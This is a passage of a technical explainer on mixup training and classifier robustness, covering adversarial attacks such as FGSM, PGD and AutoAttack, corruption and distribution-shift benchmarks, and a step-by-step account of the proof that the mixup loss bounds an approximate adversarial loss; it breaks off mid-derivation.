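# Mixup and robustness to adversarial perturbations and distribution shift

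## Mixup, adversarial attacks and distribution shift: the basic ideas

Mixup trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs such as photographs into classes, on blends of training examples instead of the examples themselves. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *mixup*, mainly to make neural networks more accurate on new data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it cut the test error of one common network from 5.6% to 4.2%. Zhang and colleagues also expected mixup to make networks more robust, meaning that they stay accurate when inputs differ from the training data. Inputs can differ because an attacker has deliberately altered them, because fog or a bad lens has degraded them, or because someone collected them differently. Each case has its own tests, and a model that does well on one may not do well on another.

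### How mixup works

At each training step mixup draws two examples at random, together with a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1, and forms

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

Here x is the list of an image's pixel values, and y is a one-hot label, a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 everywhere else.

Take a photograph of a cat, a photograph of a dog, and λ = 0.7. Where a pixel has brightness 200 in the cat picture and 100 in the dog picture, the mixed pixel has 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. Repeated for every pixel, this gives something like a double exposure in which the cat is the stronger image. With the classes ordered cat, dog, ship, the label becomes (0.7, 0.3, 0). The network outputs a probability p for each class, and the cross-entropy loss on this example is

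$$-0.7\ln p_{\text{cat}} - 0.3\ln p_{\text{dog}}.$$

When an image's mixed label is 70% cat and 30% dog, a network that predicts 99% cat and 1% dog incurs a loss of 1.39. The loss falls to 0.76 at 90% and 10%, and reaches its minimum of 0.61 at 70% and 30%, so it penalizes too much confidence in the dominant class. With ordinary one-hot labels, the cross-entropy loss falls to zero when the network predicts every training label with certainty, but *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) points out that the mixup loss has a minimum above zero. A mixup training loss that levels off well above zero may therefore already be near its minimum.

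The mixing weight λ is drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(α−1)(1−λ)^(α−1). The distribution is symmetric around one half, and a larger α concentrates it more tightly there. At α = 1 every λ is equally likely. Below 1 the density is highest near 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, about two thirds of draws give one of the two images a weight above 0.9, so most mixed images look nearly ordinary. With α = 8, fewer than one draw in ten thousand does so. As α approaches 0, mixup becomes ordinary training, and as α approaches infinity, the network trains only on equal averages of two images. Zhang and colleagues used α = 1 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, they got better accuracy with values between 0.1 and 0.4 and found that large values made the network underfit.

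Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the n training examples. Mixup instead minimises the average loss over pairs of these examples and over mixing weights.

$$L_{\text{ERM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big), \qquad L_{\text{mix}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}_\lambda\,\ell\big(f(\tilde{x}),\tilde{y}\big)$$

The ERM loss depends on the network f only at the training points, so a large network can minimise it by memorising them and behave in any way between them. The mixup loss also depends on f along the straight lines that join the points. Mixup adds very little computation, because a program can shuffle a batch of images and blend it with the unshuffled copy. *On Mixup Regularization* (2020) shows that the mixup loss is equivalent to ordinary training on a modified dataset, in which each input and label undergoes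 a fixed transformation and then random perturbations that average to zero.

The two losses can have different solutions even when a perfect fit exists. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a regression example with inputs −1, 0 and 1 and targets 1, 0 and 1. The curve y = x² passes through all three points, so its ERM loss is zero. Mixing the two outer points always produces the target 1, but the mixed input can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, where the curve is below 1 by two thirds on average. Mixup therefore pushes the curve upwards, away from data it had fitted exactly, and biases the model towards straight lines even where the true function is curved.

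That preference was the original reason to hope for robustness. Zhang and colleagues argued that linear behaviour between training points reduces "undesirable oscillations" on inputs outside the training set. They also argued that mixup penalises the input gradient (the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels) along the most plausible directions, those that lead to other training examples. If the input gradient is small, a small change to the image changes the loss only a little, to a first approximation.

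### Adversarial perturbations and the attacks that find them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input, chosen to make the classifier get the answer wrong. The size of δ is measured by a norm and limited to a radius ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. The ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which lets an attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels. For CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, common radii are 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, so results at the two radii are not comparable.

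Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model and must work from its outputs, or build adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope they transfer. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise evaluators to assume the attacker has full knowledge, because a defence that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands black-box attackers, but not the reverse.

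Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker's problem into the training objective itself. For a network with weights θ, the adversarial loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

the average of the worst loss an attacker can cause within the radius. Adversarial training tries to minimise this quantity directly, by generating adversarial examples against the current network and training on them. A theorem of 2020 ties the mixup loss to an approximate version of it.

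Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so attacks approximate it. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes one gradient and moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the pixels, this would be the best possible ℓ∞ attack. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives a well-known example in which a change of 0.007 per pixel changed a network's classification of a photograph from panda, at 57.7% confidence, to gibbon, at 99.3%.

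Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from FGSM's success that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε can shift the output by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes visibly. This explanation seems to conflict with the case for mixup, which encourages linearity along the lines between training images. The conflict is smaller than it seems because those images lie much further apart than any usual attack radius, and a straight transition over a long distance has a gentle slope. But an attacker can move in directions that lead towards no other training image, where the mixup loss does not directly control the slope.

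Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single large step with many small ones:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^t + \eta\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

The step size is η, and the projection Π brings the image back inside the allowed radius whenever a step leaves it. Because PGD recomputes the gradient at each new point, it can follow a curved loss surface where FGSM would overshoot. PGD usually starts from a random point within the radius. Iterative FGSM (I-FGSM), used in many older experiments, is nearly the same attack without the random start. The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. This is only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst allowed perturbations, since a better attack might find more errors.

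PGD can itself fail. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. Multiply all of a network's class scores by a large constant and its decisions stay the same, but its probabilities move so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero and PGD has nothing to follow. Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks:

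- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, which halves its own step size when progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD on a loss built from a ratio of score differences, so that rescaling the scores has no effect. This version aims at specific wrong classes.
- FAB, a gradient-based attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks, and the evaluator has no settings to tune. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published deterministic defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it remains a popular benchmark, which is why *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*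 (2026) uses it.

### Gradient masking

The rescaled network above is an example of gradient masking, in which the gradients vanish or mislead the attack but the adversarial examples still exist. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) named the problem and got around it by crafting adversarial examples on a substitute model with usable gradients. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on some form of masking. They broke six of those completely and the seventh in part.

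Some defences mask gradients by design, through operations that have no derivative, through randomness at test time, or through computations so deep that gradients explode or vanish. A mixup-trained network contains no such component. It is an ordinary network once training ends, so any masking would have to be something it learned. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
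- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- Attacks with no limit on the radius still fail on some images.
- Random sampling within the radius finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger radius does not raise the success rate.

Each of the five signs should be impossible if the gradient attack works properly. For instance, a one-step attack should not beat an iterative white-box attack, which can do everything the one-step attack can. Evaluators also try transfer attacks and gradient-free attacks, and check that doubling the number of iterations makes no difference. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on FGSM alone, since a network can defeat it by having a gradient that points the wrong way close to each image. Even if none of the five signs appears, gradients may still be masked. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense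 of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample that passes the whole list although masking is the main source of its apparent robustness.

### Corruptions, natural shift and subpopulation shift

Corruption benchmarks have no attacker. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took ImageNet's validation images and applied 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, each at five severities, to make ImageNet-C. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C do the same for the smaller datasets. Models must not train on these corruptions. To stop hard corruptions from dominating the average, they divide a model's error on each corruption c, summed over severities s, by that of AlexNet, an older network:

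$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) averages a network's error relative to AlexNet's over the 15 corruption types, and lower is better. A standard ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%. It scores 66% on fog, which means it makes about two thirds as many errors in synthetic fog as AlexNet does. On the CIFAR versions, researchers usually report the average error with no reference model.

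In a natural distribution shift, the test images are unedited. ImageNetV2, for example, is a second ImageNet test set that researchers collected by reproducing the original procedure, and standard models make more errors on it than on the original. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found that accuracy on the original test set predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, so any method that raises ordinary accuracy will appear to help under the shift. They therefore define effective robustness as a model's accuracy on the shifted set minus the accuracy that the trend among standard models predicts for it, which makes the effective robustness of any model on the trend line zero, however accurate the model is.

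In subpopulation shift, the training and test data contain the same groups in different proportions. The usual example is Waterbirds, a dataset for classifying birds as landbirds or waterbirds, with each type shown on land and water backgrounds. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are rare in the data (*Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation*, 2023). The largest of the four groups has 3,498 of the 4,795 training images and the smallest has 56 (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, *Change is Hard*, 2023). A classifier could get all 56 wrong and still reach 98.8% training accuracy. Models are therefore usually scored by worst-group accuracy, their accuracy on the group they handle worst. The corresponding training objective is to minimise the loss under the least favourable mixture of groups.

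### Why one kind of robustness need not bring another

Corruption tests measure average performance, while attacks measure the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it immediately. A model can therefore have good accuracy under random noise and zero accuracy under attack.

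The reverse inference also fails. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) explain why in terms of the spatial frequencies of images. Noise alters fine detail, which is high-frequency information, while fog and low contrast alter broad areas of light and dark. Adversarial training and training on noisy images both push a network to ignore fine detail and rely on the broad pattern, which improves accuracy on images with noise and many kinds of blur but lowers it on images with fog or altered contrast. In one case they cite, adversarial training lowered accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%. Frequency is only part of the explanation, however. When they trained a network on noise with the same frequency profile as fog, its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%.

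Natural shift is even further removed, since it can change the scenes, objects and lighting together. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and compared effective robustness on ImageNetV2 with robustness to synthetic changes. Excluding the standard models, the correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for PGD attacks. In Waterbirds, a network that relies on the background instead of the bird can be stable under noise and still fail on an unperturbed image of a waterbird in a forest. Even within subpopulation shift, Yang and colleagues found that the 20 training methods they compared on 12 datasets improved robustness to some types of group imbalance but not others.

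## The proof that the mixup loss bounds an approximate adversarial loss

Mixup blends training images with other random images without searching for the most harmful change, so it is not obvious why it should help against an attacker. The main theoretical argument that it does comes from *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (2020), by Zhang, Deng and colleagues, a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who proposed mixup. Their theorem covers certain two-class models that already classify every training example correctly. For these models, an approximation to the mixup loss is always at least as large as an approximation to the adversarial loss at a particular radius, so if training makes the first small, the second must be small too.

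The proof first rewrites mixup as training on perturbed inputs with unchanged labels. It then approximates both the mixup loss and the adversarial loss using the model's slope and curvature at the training points, and compares the two approximations term by term.

With two classes, the label y is 0 or 1 and the model needs only one output, a score f(x). A positive score means class 1. The model's probability for class 1 is p = 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))), and the logistic loss is

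$$\ell(f(x),y) = \ln\big(1+e^{f(x)}\big) - y f(x).$$

This is the cross-entropy loss for two classes. It equals −ln p when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when the label is 0. Its first derivative with respect to the score is p − y, the model's error on the example. Its second derivative is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The proof uses both derivatives repeatedly.

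### Turning mixed labels into moved inputs

The label y enters the logistic loss only through the term −yf(x), so the loss is linear in the label. The loss on a mixed label is therefore a weighted average of the losses on the two original labels:

$$\ell\big(f(\tilde{x}),\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j\big) = \lambda\,\ell\big(f(\tilde{x}),y_i\big) + (1-\lambda)\,\ell\big(f(\tilde{x}),y_j\big).$$

Suppose a blended picture is 70% cat and 30% dog. Training on it with the label "70% cat, 30% dog" has the same average effect as labeling it "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30% of the time. So one can replace the mixed label with a single label chosen at random, using the label of x_i with probability λ and the label of x_j otherwise.

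In this description mixup draws λ from Beta(α, α) and then tosses the coin. The same pairs of results come up equally often if the coin toss comes first and λ second. The coin is then fair, because neither image has priority, but its result carries information about λ. If the coin picked the label of x_i, then λ was probably large. Bayes' rule multiplies the density of λ by λ, which gives

$$\lambda\cdot\lambda^{\alpha-1}(1-\lambda)^{\alpha-1} = \lambda^{\alpha}(1-\lambda)^{\alpha-1}.$$

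This is the density of a Beta(α + 1, α) distribution, up to a constant. Statisticians call the property Beta–Bernoulli conjugacy: a Beta distribution is still a Beta distribution after one learns the result of the coin toss. If the coin picked the label of x_j, swapping the names of the two images leads to the same distribution. The mixup loss is therefore

$$L_{\text{mix}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\lambda\sim\text{Beta}(\alpha+1,\,\alpha)}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\;\ell\big(f(\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)r),\,y_i\big),$$

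where r is a random training input. Nothing is approximate so far. Every example keeps its own label, and its input moves a fraction 1 − λ of the way towards r. The average fraction is

$$\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda] = \frac{\alpha}{2\alpha+1},$$

which is one seventh at α = 0.2 and one third at α = 1, and approaches one half as α grows. Single moves can be much longer. At α = 1, a quarter of them go more than halfway, so the model trains on an input that consists mostly of r but has the label of x_i.

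Archambault, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *MixUp as Directional Adversarial Training*, had already proved this equivalence for any loss that is linear in the label and any distribution of λ. They chose the name because adversarial training also changes an input and keeps its label. But mixup picks the direction at random, so the equivalence on its own does not bound the worst case.

### Three regularisers

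Let a = 1 − λ be the fraction of the distance that an input moves. At a = 0, where λ = 1, the input is still at x_i. Zhang, Deng and colleagues expand the loss around that point, keeping the terms in a and a² and dropping the rest. After averaging over examples, directions and distances, they get

$$L_{\text{mix}} \approx \tilde{L}_{\text{mix}} = L_{\text{ERM}} + R_1 + R_2 + R_3,$$

$$R_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]}{n}\sum_{i}(p_i-y_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}(\bar{x}-x_i),$$

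$$R_2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(1-\lambda)^2]}{2n}\sum_{i}p_i(1-p_i)\;\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\big(\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}(r-x_i)\big)^2\Big],$$

$$R_3 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(1-\lambda)^2]}{2n}\sum_{i}(p_i-y_i)\;\mathbb{E}_r\Big[(r-x_i)^{\top}\nabla^2 f(x_i)(r-x_i)\Big].$$

This is their Lemma 3.1, written for the logistic loss. Here p_i is the model's probability for class 1 at x_i, and x̄ is the average training input. ∇f(x_i) is the gradient of the score with respect to the input, and ∇²f(x_i) is the matrix of second derivatives, which measure curvature.

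R1 depends on how the score changes on the way from x_i to the average input. For an example of class 1, the error p_i − y_i is negative, so R1 adds to the loss if the score falls and subtracts from it if the score rises. A steeper fall adds more, and the amount is weighted by the error on the example. R1 can be negative, so it does not always act as a penalty.

R2 averages the squared slope of the score along the lines to the other training inputs. It is never negative, and it is the term that most resembles a direct penalty on the input gradient. Its weight p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a prediction of 50% but only about 0.01 for one of 99%, so examples on which the model is confident contribute little. R3 depends on the score's curvature along the same lines. It can be positive or negative, like R1, and is zero for a linear model.

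The dropped terms are negligible when a is small, but with α = 1 the average a is one third. Zhang, Deng and colleagues therefore tested the approximation on two-moons, an artificial dataset of points in the plane forming two interlocking crescents. They trained a logistic regression and a two-layer neural network on the exact mixup loss and again on the approximate one, starting from the same random weights. The loss curves stayed close on both training and test data. Park, Yun and Chun (2022), in *A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation*, repeated the check for logistic regression with α = 1 and also found close agreement. Two-moons has only two input dimensions, far fewer than the thousands in images.

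### The adversarial loss, approximated the same way

The simplest case is logistic regression with the score f(x) = θᵀx, which has one weight per input value and no constant (bias) term. The gradient of this score with respect to the input is the weight vector θ at every point.

Let d be the number of values in each input, and suppose the attacker may move each input by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε√d. The factor √d makes the result also cover ℓ∞ attacks of size ε, because changing all d values by ε moves the input by an ℓ2 distance of exactly ε√d.

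For a small change δ, the second-order expansion of the loss is

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + (p-y)\,\delta^{\top}\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,(\delta^{\top}\theta)^2.$$

The attack affects the loss only through δᵀθ, so the attacker should spend the whole radius moving along θ, in whichever of the two directions makes the error worse. That choice maximises the linear and the quadratic term together. Writing η for the radius, the result (Lemma 3.2) is

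$$\tilde{\ell}_{\text{adv}}(\eta) = \ell + \eta\,|p-y|\,\|\theta\| + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\|\theta\|^2.$$

Zhang, Deng and colleagues compared this approximation with the true adversarial loss on the two-moons dataset at a radius of 0.5. The approximation was close for logistic regression, and so was the corresponding formula for a two-layer network.

### Comparing the two losses

Both approximations now consist of the ordinary loss, a term with |p − y| or p − y, and a term with p(1 − p). A linear model has no curvature, so R3 is zero. It remains to show that R1 is at least as large as the linear term of the adversarial loss, and that R2 is at least as large as its quadratic term.

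For R1, the proof needs centred inputs, meaning that the average training input x̄ is zero. The statement of the theorem does not list this condition, but the proof uses it. Subtracting the average training image from every image is enough to satisfy it. The term then simplifies to

$$R_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]}{n}\sum_i (y_i-p_i)\,\theta^{\top}x_i.$$

Next comes the assumption that the model classifies every training example correctly. An example of class 1 then has a positive score θᵀx_i and a positive y_i − p_i. An example of class 0 has a negative score and a negative y_i − p_i. Either way the product is positive, and it equals

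$$|p_i-y_i|\,\|\theta\|\,\|x_i\|\,|\cos(\theta,x_i)|,$$

where cos(θ, x_i) is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input. The last assumption is that no training input is too short: every x_i has length at least c_x√d, for some positive constant c_x. Replacing each length by this minimum can only lower R1, and what remains is exactly the linear term of the adversarial loss, with radius

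$$\varepsilon_i\sqrt{d}, \qquad \varepsilon_i = |\cos(\theta,x_i)|\;c_x\;\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda].$$

R2 needs two more steps. With centred inputs, the average squared slope towards r splits into two parts,

$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[(\theta^{\top}(r-x_i))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[(\theta^{\top}r)^2\big] + (\theta^{\top}x_i)^2.$$

The proof discards the part that depends on r, which is never negative. It then replaces E[(1 − λ)²] by the square of E[1 − λ], which is never larger. The result is at least the quadratic term of the adversarial loss at the same radius. Putting the pieces together gives Theorem 3.1:

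$$\tilde{L}_{\text{mix}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde{\ell}_{\text{adv}}\big(\varepsilon_i\sqrt{d};\,x_i,y_i\big).$$

The decision boundary of this model is the set of points where θᵀx = 0, and the distance from x_i to it is ‖x_i‖·|cos(θ, x_i)|. The radius for x_i is therefore at most a fraction α/(2α + 1) of its distance from the boundary. The radius shrinks to zero as α approaches 0, as expected, because mixup then becomes ordinary training.

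In a small example of the comparison, the training points are (2, 0) with label 1 and (−2, 0) with label 0, and the model has weights θ = (0.6, 0.8). The scores are 1.2 and −1.2, so the model assigns a probability of about 77% to the correct label for each point. The cosine of the angle between θ and each point has absolute value 0.6, both points have length 2, and the average move at α = 1 is one third, so the radius is 0.6 × 2 × 1/3 = 0.4.

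| | Mixup loss, α = 1 | Adversarial loss, radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.263 | 0.263 |
| Linear term | 0.093 | 0.093 |
| Quadratic term | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| Approximate total | 0.399 | 0.370 |
| Exact loss | 0.407 | 0.371 |

The linear terms are equal because both points have the minimum length. The losses differ only in the quadratic term, which is three times as large in the mixup loss. Discarding the part with r accounts for a factor of 2, and replacing the average of the squares with the square of the average accounts for a factor of 1.5.

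The argument depends on correct classification. If the model puts x_i on the wrong side of the boundary, that example's contribution to R1 is negative, and the inequality can fail. Zhang, Deng and colleagues respond that in many practical cases training reaches zero classification errors on the training set. Before that point, mixup may have the opposite effect. *MixupE* (2022) examines the coefficient that links the first-order term to the size of the input gradient. If the coefficient is negative, minimising the mixup loss tends to make the gradient larger. For two residual networks on CIFAR-10, it was negative for at least some images and outputs early in training.

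Theorem 3.1 also has a version with one common radius for all examples, which uses the smallest cosine in the training set. A single training point near the boundary is enough to bring this cosine close to zero, and a large dataset is likely to contain one. Theorem 3.2 avoids the problem for logistic regression. It assumes that a fixed share of inputs have a cosine of at least some τ with every weight vector that minimises the approximate mixup loss. With high probability, there is then a common radius that does not shrink as the training set grows, though it depends on τ, that share and how confident the predictions are.

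Zhang, Deng and colleagues interpreted the theorem as explaining robustness to small attacks, which tend to be one-step attacks such as FGSM. They left open whether combining mixup with adversarial training would also protect against iterative attacks.

### From logistic regression to neural networks

The proof for logistic regression used only two facts about the model: the score equals the input gradient times the input, and the curvature is zero. Both also hold for a large family of neural networks.

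A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. In other words, it multiplies its input by 1 or by 0. For a given image, a ReLU network without biases is therefore just a product of matrices applied to x:

$$f(x) = W_L D_{L-1} W_{L-1}\cdots D_1 W_1 x.$$

The matrices W are the weights, and each D is diagonal, with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. A small enough change to x leaves the pattern of active units as it is, except at the kinks where some unit is about to switch. The network is then linear close to x, and its gradient is the product of all the matrices in front of x. It follows that, almost everywhere,

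$$f(x) = \nabla f(x)^{\top}x, \qquad \nabla^2 f(x) = 0.$$

Max-pooling, which passes on only the largest of several values, has the same property.

The absence of biases matters here because a bias can make the score differ from the gradient times the input. For example, a single unit with a bias of −1 computes f(x) = max(0, x − 1). At x = 3 the score is 2, but the gradient times the input is 3. In a network without biases, the two are equal, and doubling every input value always doubles the score.

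With these two facts the proof goes through as before, with ∇f(x_i) in place of θ. R3 vanishes because the curvature is zero, and R1 becomes

$$R_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]}{n}\sum_i (y_i-p_i)\,f(x_i),$$

which is positive when the network classifies every training example correctly. The result is Theorem 3.3. It has the same inequality and the same formula for the radius, except that the cosine is now the one between an input and the network's gradient at that input:

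$$\varepsilon_i = |\cos(\nabla f(x_i),x_i)|\;c_x\;\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda].$$

Theorem 3.3 keeps the other conditions of Theorem 3.1: two classes, the logistic loss, centred inputs and a minimum input length. Like Theorem 3.1, it compares second-order approximations, which treat the network as linear all the way from x_i to r and throughout the attack radius.

In logistic regression every input shares one gradient, but in a network the gradient differs from input to input, and nothing in the theorem prevents the cosine from being tiny. Zhang, Deng and colleagues give a reason to expect it to grow during training. The size of the score is

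$$|f(x_i)| = \|\nabla f(x_i)\|\,\|x_i\|\,|\cos(\nabla f(x_i),x_i)|.$$

Once the training accuracy is 100%, the logistic loss can fall further only if the scores grow. They can grow through a larger cosine or a larger gradient, so the formula does not establish that the cosine will grow. Mixup also weakens the pressure towards large scores, because mixed labels penalise excessive confidence.

They tested the idea on 100 random points, each with 10 input values and labelled by which side of a random plane through the origin it fell on. The network had two hidden layers of 50 units. They switched off weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, because it would have limited the size of the gradient and so raised the cosine for a trivial reason. The smallest cosine over the 100 points rose from 2.27 × 10⁻⁵ before training to 6.11 × 10⁻² after it, and for several points the cosine was above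 0.8.

The smallest cosine therefore rose by a factor of about 2,700 but was still small. At α = 1, a cosine of 0.061 gives a common radius of about 2% of the length of the shortest input. The individual radii ε_i√d are much larger, up to about a quarter of that length, for the points with high cosines. A toy problem with 10 input values and a linear rule is also weak evidence about networks that classify photographs.

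### A second expansion of the same loss

Carratino, Cissé and colleagues independently expanded the mixup loss in *On Mixup Regularization*, also in 2020. They started from a different point, and their formula shows an effect of mixup that is harder to see in R1 to R3.

They do not convert mixed labels into hard ones. In each pair they take the image with the larger weight as the main one and average over everything that can be mixed into it. On average, this pulls both the input and the label towards the mean of the training set:

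$$\tilde{x}_i = \bar{x}+\bar{\lambda}(x_i-\bar{x}), \qquad \tilde{y}_i = \bar{y}+\bar{\lambda}(y_i-\bar{y}),$$

where λ̄ is the average of the larger mixing weight. At α = 1 it is 3/4. With two equally common classes, a label of 1 becomes 0.875 and a label of 0 becomes 0.125. Individual mixed examples then scatter around these shrunken points, and Carratino and colleagues expand the loss around the shrunken points instead of the original ones.

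The scatter averages to zero, so there is no first-order term. But the input and the label scatter together, because a blend that contains more dog also has more dog in its label. For the logistic loss, the terms that involve the input gradient at each shrunken point come to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p_i(1-p_i)\,\nabla f^{\top}S_i\nabla f \;-\; c_i^{\top}\nabla f.$$

S_i is the covariance of the input scatter, and c_i is the covariance between the input scatter and the label scatter. The quadratic part penalises any slope, much as R2 does. The linear part rewards a slope that follows the way labels change with inputs across the training set. Together they are smallest when

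$$\nabla f = \frac{S_i^{-1}c_i}{p_i(1-p_i)},$$

which is the slope of a linear regression of labels on inputs, scaled up by a factor that depends on the prediction. In this approximation, then, mixup pulls the gradient towards that of a good linear model, not towards zero. Dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, has a similar penalty that does pull the gradient towards zero.

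Linear regression with squared error is a useful test case because the second-order expansions are exact. Carratino and colleagues prove that the best linear model under the mixup loss is still the ordinary least-squares solution. Lemma 3.1 gives the same result. For centred inputs and no bias, R1 and R2 add up to −E[1 − λ] times the part of the ordinary loss that depends on the model, which rescales the loss without moving its minimum. R2 alone would shrink the slope, but R1 exactly cancels this effect. A gradient penalty in the mixup loss therefore does not show that mixup makes gradients smaller.

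The shrunken labels can also keep the penalty active, even on easy examples. Its weight p(1 − p) approaches zero as predictions become confident, but a label of 0.875 discourages such confidence. Carratino and colleagues suggest that this interaction may be why mixing the inputs without mixing the labels works poorly.

They tested their approximation on real images by training LeNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They had to leave out the curvature term because it made training unstable, but training on the approximate loss still gave loss and accuracy curves similar to those of real mixup. This is better evidence than the two-moons experiment that a second-order expansion can describe mixup. However, the test used their expansion around shrunken points, while the robustness theorem uses the other expansion.

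Their version is also harder to compare with an adversarial loss, because the leading term of that loss grows in proportion to the radius, and an expansion without a first-order term has no corresponding term. Zhang, Deng and colleagues say that the simpler form of their regularisers allowed them to prove a result about robustness.

### Other methods with the same bound

Other researchers have adapted the proof to related methods. *NoisyMix* (2022) gives a similar upper bound for a method that combines mixup with added noise and a penalty on unstable predictions. In *GenLabel* (2022), Sohn, Shang and colleagues relabel each mixed point according to how likely each class is to produce it, and prove that this makes logistic regression and fully connected ReLU networks more robust than plain mixup does. *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification* (2024) uses the ReLU argument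 to justify using mixup to remove a hidden trigger that an attacker has planted in a network.

Park and colleagues give the broadest version, extending the expansion and the adversarial bound to a class of mixing methods that includes CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another instead of blending the two. They find that R1 is the same for every method in the class and that only R2 and R3 differ. In those terms, mixup gives every pair of pixels the same weight, while CutMix gives more weight to pairs that lie close together, because one rectangle tends to cover both. But R1 determines the radius, and the lower bound on R2 also holds across the class, so the argument leads to the same radius for mixup and CutMix. The bound therefore cannot explain any difference in robustness they show in practice.

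## How much the bound guarantees

Zhang, Deng and colleagues proved that an approximate mixup loss is at least as large as an approximate adversarial loss. How much protection this gives depends on the perturbation radius, on what a low adversarial loss rules out, and on how close the approximations are to the real losses. Simple calculations from the theorem's definitions settle much of this. Unless a paper is named, these calculations are deductions, not published findings.

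### The radius and the distance to the boundary

In logistic regression, the theorem's radius around a training example is at most a fraction α/(2α + 1) of the example's distance from the decision boundary. A similar limit follows for the neural networks in Theorem 3.3. Their score equals the gradient times the input, so

$$|\cos(\nabla f(x_i),x_i)|\;\|x_i\| = \frac{|f(x_i)|}{\|\nabla f(x_i)\|}.$$

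The right-hand side is the linearised distance to the boundary. It is how far one would have to move x_i along the gradient to bring the score to zero if the slope stayed the same all the way. No training input is shorter than c_x√d, so the protected radius satisfies

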